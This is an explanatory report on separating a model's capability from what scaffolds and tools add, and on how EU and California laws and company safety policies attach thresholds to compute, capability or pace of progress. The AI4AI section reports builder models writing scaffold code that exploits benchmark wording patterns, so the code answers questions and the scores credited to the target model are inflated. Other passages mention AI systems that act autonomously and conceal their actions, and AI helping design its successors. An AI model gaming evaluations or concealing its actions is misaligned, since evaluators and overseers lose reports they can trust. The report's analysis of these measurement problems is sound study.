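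A more basic weakness is that the gain depends on how much extra training compute would have raised the score. Suppose a scaffold adds five points. If ten times the training compute would add ten points, the scaffold's gain is about 3. If it would add only one point, the gain is 100,000, although the scaffold still adds five points. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of methods on a mathematics benchmark, and thought such estimates implausible.

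The choice of models also matters. Chain-of-thought prompting produced a gain of about 9 on several benchmarks with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had received too little training for its size. With a different family of models and tests that were mostly less mathematical, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which prevented a meaningful estimate.

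The measure is undefined when a bare model can't do the task at all. No amount of training lets a model open a web page or run a test without a scaffold, so *C*′ doesn't exist for those tasks, and the measure can't be applied to many of the agents in use today. The estimates are best read as historical evidence that additions that took little compute were often worth a large increase in training compute for the models of 2020 to 2023. They don't measure what a scaffold adds to a current model, and multiplying the gains of several methods would probably overstate their combined effect.

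### Scaffolds written by stronger models

Credit becomes harder to assign when another model writes the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (August 2026) asked eight models to build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and tested them on four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe and want. Each builder received 195 questions with answers, wrote a program around GPT-5.4-mini, and revised it after seeing the mistakes. The researchers then ran each finished program on the full set of 3,900 questions.

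| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no scaffold | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, no scaffold | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffolds it wrote itself | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 scaffolds | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

All 57 scaffolds beat the baseline, by an average of 27.5 points. The best, written by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%. On these tests, adding a scaffold raised the score more than upgrading to the larger GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the scaffold. This doesn't mean the small model is more capable than the large one, because GPT-5.4 was tested without a scaffold.

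The baseline was also oddly low on MMToM-QA, one of the four benchmarks. Each question has two options, so guessing would give about 50%, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.2%. Something other than weak reasoning may have lowered the score, such as answers in a form the grader couldn't read. Every scaffold included code to enforce the answer format.

The larger problem is that GPT-5.4-mini often didn't answer the questions. Many builders found patterns in the sample and wrote ordinary code to exploit them. In BigToM, another of the benchmarks, the answer often depends on whether a character saw something change, and code can usually detect this from the wording. In one run, code written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered essentially all 3,900 questions and scored 87.9%. This counts as GPT-5.4-mini's score, but it would have been the same with any other model in its place.

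The best run was an extreme case, with code answering 86% of the questions. A scaffold written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.0% while leaving more than half of the questions to GPT-5.4-mini. But scaffolds that answered more questions in code generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72.

Qian and colleagues argue that finding such patterns is part of what a good builder should do, not cheating. They suggest using the set-up to test builders, and one of their results supports this. When they varied only how much Opus 4.7 reasoned while writing its scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 71.1% at the lowest setting to 85.6% at the highest. The target model stayed the same, so the difference must come from the builder. But a high score reached by using patterns in BigToM's wording is poor evidence that the builder, the target or the finished program understands other minds.

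Five of the builders also wrote scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is better at these tests than GPT-5.4-mini. Its average score rose from 76.1% to 87.1%, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 48.8% to 75.0% with scaffolds from the same builders. The weaker model gained more, the reverse of the invented example. The Shapley value would assign 19.7 of the 38.3 points between the lowest and highest of these scores to the better model and 18.6 to the scaffolds.

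The same formula can credit a model that does nothing. Suppose the scaffold answered every question with its own code, never calling the model, and scored 90% with either model. The better model would add 27.3 points without the scaffold and none with it, so its Shapley share would still be 13.7 points. A more informative check is to replace the model with a much weaker one, or with random guesses, and see how far the score falls.

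The finished program's ability therefore came from several sources. The builder analysed the sample, the researchers supplied the labelled answers, and GPT-5.4-mini handled whatever the code left to it. Once the program exists, anyone with a copy can use it without the builder, so the score of 91.2% measures the performance of the program and the model it calls.

### Training a scaffold's gains into the model

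Developers can also move ability from the scaffold into the model by training the model to do on its own what a prompt or scaffold used to make it do, as they did with chain-of-thought. If this always worked, it would matter less whether an ability belonged to the model or the scaffold, because any gain from a scaffold would preview what the next model could do alone.

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026), Gai, Block and Risteski tested when it succeeds. They trained very small models, with two layers and about 680,000 parameters, on two tasks. One was to write strings from a Dyck language, in which every bracket closes in the right order, so "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. The other was a five-by-five version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target.

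They then put each model in a scaffold and called the pair the teacher. One scaffold, VGB, let the model undo steps that a verifier rated as lowering the chance of success. Another, A\* search, kept a list of positions to explore and used the model to choose the two most promising moves from each. Finally, they trained a student model of the same size on written records of the teacher's work and tested it without a scaffold.

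The students fell well short of their teachers. On Sokoban, the A\* teacher solved 99% of puzzles like those in training and 98% of a set whose solutions were mostly longer. Students that started from the original model scored about the same as that model, and students trained from scratch on the records scored lower. Giving the VGB student 20 times as many records made almost no difference.

Gai and colleagues found three changes that narrowed the gap:

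- **A larger student.** With VGB, the largest students overtook the teacher on Sokoban. With A\*, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 as the students grew, but none closed it.
- **A simpler scaffold.** On the bracket task, they replaced VGB with a rule that deletes the last four symbols whenever a verifier spots an error. A same-size student reached 97.0% on familiar strings, close to the 99.6% of a teacher with a perfect verifier. On strings with a different mix of brackets it reached only 67.7%, against 87.3%.
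- **More reasoning steps.** In a third task, a model simplified arithmetic expressions with 20 operators, one step at a time. Models trained to write only the first few steps did far worse alone than in a scaffold. Accuracy jumped when the chain grew from 18 steps to 19, and at that length the model matched the scaffold.

These scaffolds gave the models a lot of help. Ordinary A\* search finds a solution whenever one exists and needs no model, so the model contributed to the 99% only by shortening the search. In the arithmetic task, the scaffold sampled 16 possible next steps and used a checker that had access to the right one. So what the students failed to learn included abilities the original model never had and information that wasn't available to them when they worked alone.

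#### A theoretical limit

Gai and colleagues also proved that some scaffolds do things that certain models can't learn to do alone, however they are trained. In their example, the task is to decide whether a map of one-way roads has a route from one town to another. The model only has to look up whether a road leads directly from one given town to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the towns reached so far and asks the model about the roads out of each. With *N* towns, it needs at most *N*² questions.

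A model working alone has to decide from the whole map whether a route exists. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of rounds of parallel calculation before it writes each token. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such shallow calculations can solve TC⁰. The route problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, and most theorists believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NL. If they are right, no model of this kind can answer correctly for every map.

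Writing out a short chain of reasoning doesn't let the model solve problems outside TC⁰. Suppose the chain has *c* log₂ *n* steps, where *n* is the length of the input and *c* is a constant, and each step is one of *k* symbols. There are then only about *n* to the power *c* log₂ *k* possible chains, so a shallow circuit could check all of them at once.

The proof leaves open what models can do with longer chains. A map of 1,000 towns has a million entries in its table of roads, and log₂ of a million is about 20, so the theorem covers chains of some fixed multiple of 20 steps. For a million towns, the 20 rises only to 40. Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, and a model that can write enough of them can carry out the scaffold's search itself. The theorem also rules out only solving every possible map, so a model may still do well on most of them.

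The last experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. A scaffold called Branching made it write many solutions and combine them in stages. With 85 calls per problem, the model and scaffold together scored 43.6%. A copy of the model trained to produce the whole record in one go levelled off near 36%, compared with about 31% for the original model. Training more of the model's parameters helped little, while using a version with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. But a larger model is better at mathematics anyway, so its success doesn't show that it learned the scaffold's method.

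Together, the experiments suggest that a developer can train a model to achieve a scaffold's gains on its own if the procedure is simple enough, the model is large enough, or the model has room to write out the steps. The ability then belongs to the model instead of the scaffold, although the two together may perform no better than before.

### A fixed model with unlimited memory

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (January 2023), Schuurmans proved that a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, could carry out any computation if a simple scaffold gave it unlimited external memory. The model needed no further training.

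The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, which means that they can run any algorithm if the tape starts with the right program. Schuurmans chose one with 15 internal states and two symbols, and had the model play the part of the rule table:

1. The scaffold fetches a prompt for the machine's current state from memory, and inserts the symbol at the current place on the tape.
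2. The model outputs the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
3. The scaffold extracts these with simple pattern matching and updates the memory.
4. The cycle repeats until the model outputs an instruction to halt.

For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, the model has to output "write 0, move right, go to state B". If the machine reads a 1, it writes 1, moves right and stays in state A. There are only 29 cases, and Schuurmans checked that the model got every one right. He had set the model to always give the same output for the same input, so a computation of any length consists of steps already known to be correct.

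Without the memory, the model can read only a bounded amount of text, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, and no such system can check whether brackets balance in strings of every length. The memory removes this limit. But the setup needs very little from the model, which only has to give 29 correct responses that a printed table with 29 rows could also supply. Even so, Schuurmans found that some models failed to do this, and he couldn't get reliable answers from prompts with an "else" clause.

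Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, said that the pattern matching weakened the earlier result because it did some of the model's work. They showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro did not need it. The model applied 2,027 rules correctly from a single prompt. Each output was added to the end of a growing string while a small window moved along it. They describe the model as unaided, though something outside it still has to store the string and move the window.

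Neither result shows that a model can solve hard problems in practice, because somebody has to write the program and the method is extremely slow. If each call took a tenth of a second, a billion steps would take about three years, while an ordinary computer can do a billion simple operations in about a second.

### Why the budget and the tools have to be fixed

The universality result makes "the model plus anything it can call" useless as a description of ability. With unlimited memory and time, a model that can follow 29 rules can run any program. If a program can check the answers to a task, the system can try every possible answer until one passes. Nearly every language model would then get a perfect score, so the score would carry no information about the model.

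Tools cause the same problem on realistic budgets, because a model can call a better model as a tool. If GPT-5.4-mini is allowed to send each question to GPT-6 Astra and copy the reply, its ability with tools is close to Astra's.

To get a definite quantity, an evaluator has to fix a list of permitted tools *L* and a budget *B*. The ability of a model *M* on a task set *T* is then

A(*M*; *L*, *B*) = the maximum of S(*M*, *s*, *B*, *T*) over all scaffolds *s* that use only tools in *L*

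This maximum is a definite number, but it still permits the 87.9% run, in which the code did everything. It therefore measures what a person could achieve with the model and those tools. To find the model's contribution, an evaluator can subtract the maximum achievable with the same tools but without the model, or with an already widely available model in its place. If the list includes a search program, the small Sokoban model would contribute almost nothing.

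The budget also has to cover the work of building the scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68.1% with scaffolds it wrote itself and 87.5% with scaffolds written by GPT-5.5, on the same questions and with the same access to code. Unless the rules say who may write the scaffold and how much effort they may spend on it, both figures are equally valid measures of what GPT-5.4-mini can do with tools.

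## Laws and company policies: what their thresholds are attached to

A rule about powerful AI must specify which models it covers and how developers must test them. Legislators often use different measures for the two steps. The European Union's AI Act, for example, automatically covers a model once its developer has used enough computation to train it. The code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act requires them to test the model with tools and scaffolds. A new scaffold can therefore greatly raise a model's test results without affecting whether the law covers the model.

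### Coverage by training compute

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have decimals. The developer of such a model must assess its risks, keep them acceptable and report to the AI Office, which oversees these models for the European Commission.

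The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface, so a company's chat product is a system with a model inside it. The duties on systemic risk fall on the model's provider.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a "frontier model" is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

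Neither total includes tools, scaffolds or the budget a model gets when someone uses it. GPT-6 Astra had the same training compute when it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 as when it scored 99.9%, so its legal status was the same in both runs. Training a model to use tools does count, but it may add very little. Toolformer's extra training took about 0.1% of the compute that had gone into GPT-J. The same proportional increase would take a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations to only 9.51 × 10²⁵, still below California's threshold. Developers now use far more compute than that on reinforcement learning, so the total includes some of the work of turning a model into an agent, but none of the gain from a scaffold that someone writes afterwards.

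Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The criteria include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. Tools can therefore bring a model under the Act's systemic-risk rules, but only if officials review the model and decide to designate it.

Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria, since a developer plans a training run in advance and can count the operations. A score with tools does badly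 on both, because it doesn't exist until the developer has trained the model and someone has chosen a scaffold, a budget and a set of tasks.

Compute is harder for outsiders to verify, because developers rarely publish it. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov recalls guessing that Anthropic had originally trained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov now thinks some of those models probably took less than 10²⁶.

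A fixed compute threshold also becomes a poor guide to which models are the most advanced. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU code assumed that the rules on systemic risk would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In their statement accompanying the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, making it easier for companies to contest the presumption, or exploring thresholds that consider capabilities.

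### Most Claude models were below 10²⁶

California's higher threshold has the opposite problem, since it may miss models at the frontier. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took considerably less (Kaplan, 2026). The disclosure appears in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article mainly about proposed limits on pretraining loss. According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which California also counts.

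Three invented models show how the two legal lines work:

| | Original training | Later training | Total | Presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU | "Frontier model" in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Model B | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Model C | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

A Claude model below 10²⁶ could be like A or like B. The EU presumption would not apply to a model below a tenth of Anthropic's figure, but we can't tell from "considerably less" whether any model was that far below. The Commission could still designate a model below the EU threshold because of its capabilities. The EU code's drafters named Claude 4 Opus, from 2025, as an example of a model whose provider has these duties.

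In California, a model below the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the National Law Review explains, so this duty would not apply to Model B. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. This requirement would not cover Model B even if staff gave it excellent tools and used it for sensitive research.

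Anthropic would still be subject to the law. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, even one frontier model is a "frontier developer", and becomes a "large frontier developer" if their revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic said only "most" models, so some may be above the line, and Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable are. Anthropic says in its safety policy that it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. The duties on the company will probably continue, while those tied to individual frontier models will probably apply to only some of its releases.

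How developers count compute could also matter. They often make a new model by training an older one further, and SB 53 counts the older model's compute toward the new model's total. If Anthropic trained Model B with another 3 × 10²⁵ operations to make a new version, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the new version would be a frontier model even though the latest round of training was small. McCandlish's clarification, at least as backslashN reports it, doesn't show whether Anthropic's figures include compute from earlier models.

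The definition also doesn't mention compute used for a different model. Suppose a developer trains Model B on answers written by a much larger model. Model B could acquire some of the larger model's abilities, but the compute used to train the larger model would apparently not count towards Model B's total.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, defined its main category of frontier model as one that took over 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train. As with California's threshold, giving a model a new tool would not have changed whether it qualified. The spending requirement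 only narrowed the category, so a model below 10²⁶ operations would still have fallen outside it.

California may soon change its approach. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from November for mandatory standards and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state would also be able to cap companies' use of AI to design its successors. Such a cap would apply to an activity, which may involve many models, tools and scaffolds at once. But if it covered only frontier models as SB 53 defines them, a company could still do some of this work with a model like B.

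### What the EU code requires in a test

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter has detailed requirements on elicitation, which come much closer than the compute threshold to measuring what a model can do with tools.

The chapter applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, but signatories recognise that they should consider the software around a model and the computing resources available to it in use, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The glossary goes further and treats versions of a model "with access to different tools" as versions of the same model. When the chapter refers to a model's systemic risk, it generally means the combined risk from all the relevant versions, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. "Model" therefore has a much broader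 meaning in the code than it usually has in research on scaffolds, where adding a tool produces a different system.

The code still distinguishes the ability to use tools, which it lists as a capability of the model, from access to tools (including other AI models), which it lists as an "affordance". An affordance is roughly something the model's circumstances allow it to do. Evaluators have to consider both, because a model that is good at using a debugger poses little extra risk if nobody can give it one.

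Each risk generally needs a set of tiers, which the company must define in terms of model capabilities and be able to measure. The tests behind them must use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting the scaffold, tools, rate limits and compute available during the test, and by fine-tuning the model or improving its prompts. At a minimum, the evaluator must match two things:

- **The elicitation that likely misusers could achieve.** If the risk is that criminals will use a model to find security flaws, the evaluator has to elicit its abilities at least as well as those criminals could.
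- **The way people are expected to use the model.** This includes equivalent scaffolds and tools, based on the products that the company plans or is considering. It also includes products built on similar models, if the company knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

Meta's 2024 buffer-overflow tests would almost certainly fail the first requirement, because they left out a Python interpreter and debugger that an attacker could easily have given the model. A test that deleted a model's private reasoning after every move would probably fail the second if the company's own products kept that reasoning, as OpenAI's do.

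The requirement is also fairly clear in a case like the security test in which a model scores 20% on its own, 45% in its developer's product and 60% in an outsider's scaffold. The 20% can't be the final result, because people will use the product. If likely misusers could build a scaffold as good as the outsider's, the company also has to get a score close to 60%.

The code doesn't specify what resources those misusers have for elicitation. Its rules on protecting models from theft do define a standard outside attacker, which is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Without an equivalent definition for elicitation, two companies could make different assumptions about how much skill, money and time a misuser would put into a scaffold. Those assumptions could determine which tier a model reaches, since a larger token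 budget alone can greatly raise a model's success rate in cyber tests.

#### Time, money and a margin for error

The code also says that evaluators must have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering help to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an adequate period for most evaluations. The company must normally also involve independent evaluators, who should get adequate access, time and other resources under the same rules.

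The requirement to look for bugs would have mattered in Starace's GAIA experiment and METR's comparison of coding agents, where faulty software ended some runs early and marked some correct answers as wrong. METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation separate spurious failures, such as refusals or badly formatted tool calls, from real ones that reflect a limit of the model. An evaluator who removes the spurious failures gets a better estimate of what the model could do if someone else worked on it a little more.

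Companies must then add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, in part because the tests may not have shown everything the model can do and its capabilities may improve later. Suppose a tier begins at 50%, a model scores 40%, and the company thinks better elicitation could add 15 points. Adding a 15-point margin would put the model at 55%, so the company should treat it as having reached the tier. Under the code, each company chooses the size of its margin and must justify it in a report to the AI Office. The report must also describe how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities and include at least five randomly chosen samples of its inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

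#### When a new tool means a new assessment

Under the code, a company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include material changes in capabilities through further training, additional tools or more compute during use. They also include changes in how people build the model into products and major improvements in evaluation methods. Any of these can require a full new risk assessment.

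The deadline depends on who makes the change. If a company deliberately changes the model it offers, for example by adding a tool that makes it much better at hacking, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. If an outside team publishes a scaffold that has the same effect, the company must act within a reasonable time after it finds out, and by then other people may already be using the scaffold.

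A new scaffold therefore triggers a retest only if it undermines the company's earlier conclusion and the company learns of it. The code requires companies to keep monitoring models after release, and its suggested methods include public leaderboards, forums and software repositories, where a better scaffold is likely to appear. Companies must also normally update the report on their most capable models every six months, but can skip this if the model's capabilities and access to tools haven't changed.

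Companies also run lighter checks during development that don't have to meet these standards. They may schedule these checks by training compute, time, user access or the tools available. The checks can be simple automated tests without the full elicitation. They help companies decide when to look more closely, but a low score on one is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Company policies

AI companies' own safety policies usually start from a capability instead of an amount of compute. They differ in whose capability they mean.

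The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July lists four thresholds that call for stronger protections, and attaches them to "AI systems". Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one applies to systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. The higher one applies when a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists.

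Anthropic's policy describes that team more specifically than the EU code does, giving the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people who have recently earned doctorates at top institutions. A fair test of this threshold would therefore have to include the tools and scaffolds that such a team could afford. Because the policy describes help to users, the test would also have to compare what the team could achieve with and without the model. Even a perfect score by the model working alone would not show whether it meets the threshold.

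Another threshold depends on how people use the system. It covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. The same weights could be below this threshold in a public chatbot and above it inside an AI company, where the model could influence how its successors are trained. Because access to tools is part of the threshold, a test of the bare model could show only that one of the conditions was absent.

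The remaining threshold concerns automated research, and Anthropic currently tests it only for research on AI. The company can meet it in either of two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning up to five times what those employees cost. This limits the budget, which few other thresholds do, and allows any scaffold whose running costs fit within that limit. The second way, explained below, doesn't refer to the ability of any particular model.

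Anthropic says it can't yet describe in much detail, ahead of time, the evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. This avoids tying the policy to a test that a new scaffold could soon make obsolete. But it also gives outsiders less to check, because they have no fixed list of tools or budgets for judging whether the company tested a model properly.

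Anthropic's earlier policy, from October 2024, was more mechanical. It called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one tested. One sign of this was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with improvements in training methods. Another was six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation methods. Anthropic measured these improvements in time because it had no better way to estimate how much they added. The six-month rule was crude, but it allowed for a model improving without further training, and it didn't rely on anyone noticing a particular new scaffold.

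The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's tests aim to approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model it plans to release. Evaluators are supposed to use the best scaffolds available at the time, the most capable settings, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The tests therefore measure something close to the best system anyone could build around the model at release. AISI's tests of the two Astra models on Zero Energy, with the models' safeguards off, fit this approach well.

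The same framework calls for a new assessment if OpenAI changes a model's deployment conditions so much that the old assessment no longer applies. This rule would cover a powerful new tool in OpenAI's own product. It fits less well when an outsider writes a better scaffold for a model that OpenAI hasn't changed.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. In the February 2025 version, the company sought to test models with suitable scaffolds and other additions, so that it would also assess the systems people were likely to build with them. This is a little narrower than OpenAI's wording, because the system people are likely to build may be weaker than the best one possible. The original 2024 framework aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every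 three months of fine-tuning progress, whether or not scaffolds had changed.

All three companies name a model or an AI system in their thresholds but allow for tools when they test it. A company could comply with any of these policies and still underestimate what its model can do, because it has to use judgement to choose the scaffold. The policies are voluntary, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally following its recommendations for the whole industry.

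### A threshold met by the pace of progress

The second way to meet Anthropic's research threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research is responsible for much of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more.

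Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, which multiplies "effective" compute by 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of this growth multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate of progress has doubled if that increase takes only one year. Making researchers twice as productive may produce less than twice the progress.

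Anthropic used to assess each model separately against its research threshold. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, an earlier version of that threshold. It published its rewritten policy two weeks later.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US financial regulator. In the original, dated October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

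In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The company also wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all of its researchers and engineers. As Zinner points out, the two documents are compatible, because the system card is about one model, while the determination is about where Anthropic expects its research as a whole to go.

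No benchmark of Mythos 5.2, with or without tools, could have produced that determination, because the pace of Anthropic's research depends on many models in many scaffolds, and on the company's staff, computers and research ideas. Measuring that pace avoids having to choose a scaffold for the test, since the evidence comes from whatever tools the company uses. But it still requires dividing up credit, now among more causes. If progress doubles in a year when a company also hires more people and buys more chips, someone has to estimate how much of the increase came from AI, and the answer may depend on how these causes reinforce one another.

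Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The gap of 0.03 between 1.97 and two is too small to settle whether Anthropic crossed the threshold, because the estimate also depends on what progress would have been without AI.

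Relying on expectations makes sense for a threshold of this kind. A benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that caused it, so a company that waited for the trend to appear might act too late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which future models it is referring to, how much acceleration the company expects or when. METR reports that Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from passing on forecasts of how future models would perform. Anthropic justified these redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers move faster.

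## Whether a threshold should apply to the model alone or to the model with its tools

Current rules often use training compute to decide which models to cover, then require developers to test those models with tools. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit that would apply earlier, to the pretrained model before anyone trains it to use tools. A threshold could also apply to the bare model, to the model with the best known tools, or to each deployed system. The choice affects whether a rule lets dangerous models through (false negatives) or restricts models that aren't dangerous (false positives).

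### The raw pretrained model

Developers judge a raw pretrained model by its pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. After doing this for every token in a text, the evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

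L = −(1/N) Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss, L, is their average, 0.77. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e^L, which here is 2.15.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards and proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

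OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, places the next window of new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

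OpenAI may be close to a pretraining loss of 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 two and a half months later.

#### The case for limiting loss

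Pachocki argues that most AI development methods other than pretraining make use of intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. If they are right, a limit on the pretrained model also limits what people can get from it with tools. The Toolformer experiments give this some support, since a calculator barely helped the smallest models.

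Loss also has practical advantages. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark does. It may give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may itself be risky.

Loss is also a better guide to ability than training compute. A developer who finds a more efficient training method can produce a stronger model with the same compute, and the loss will reflect the improvement. This matters because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

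#### Kaplan's three objections

Replying for Anthropic in December, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons against relying on it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on his article, gives figures that include scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

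| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its own version of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference equals about a year of progress. A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which scored 12 points higher.

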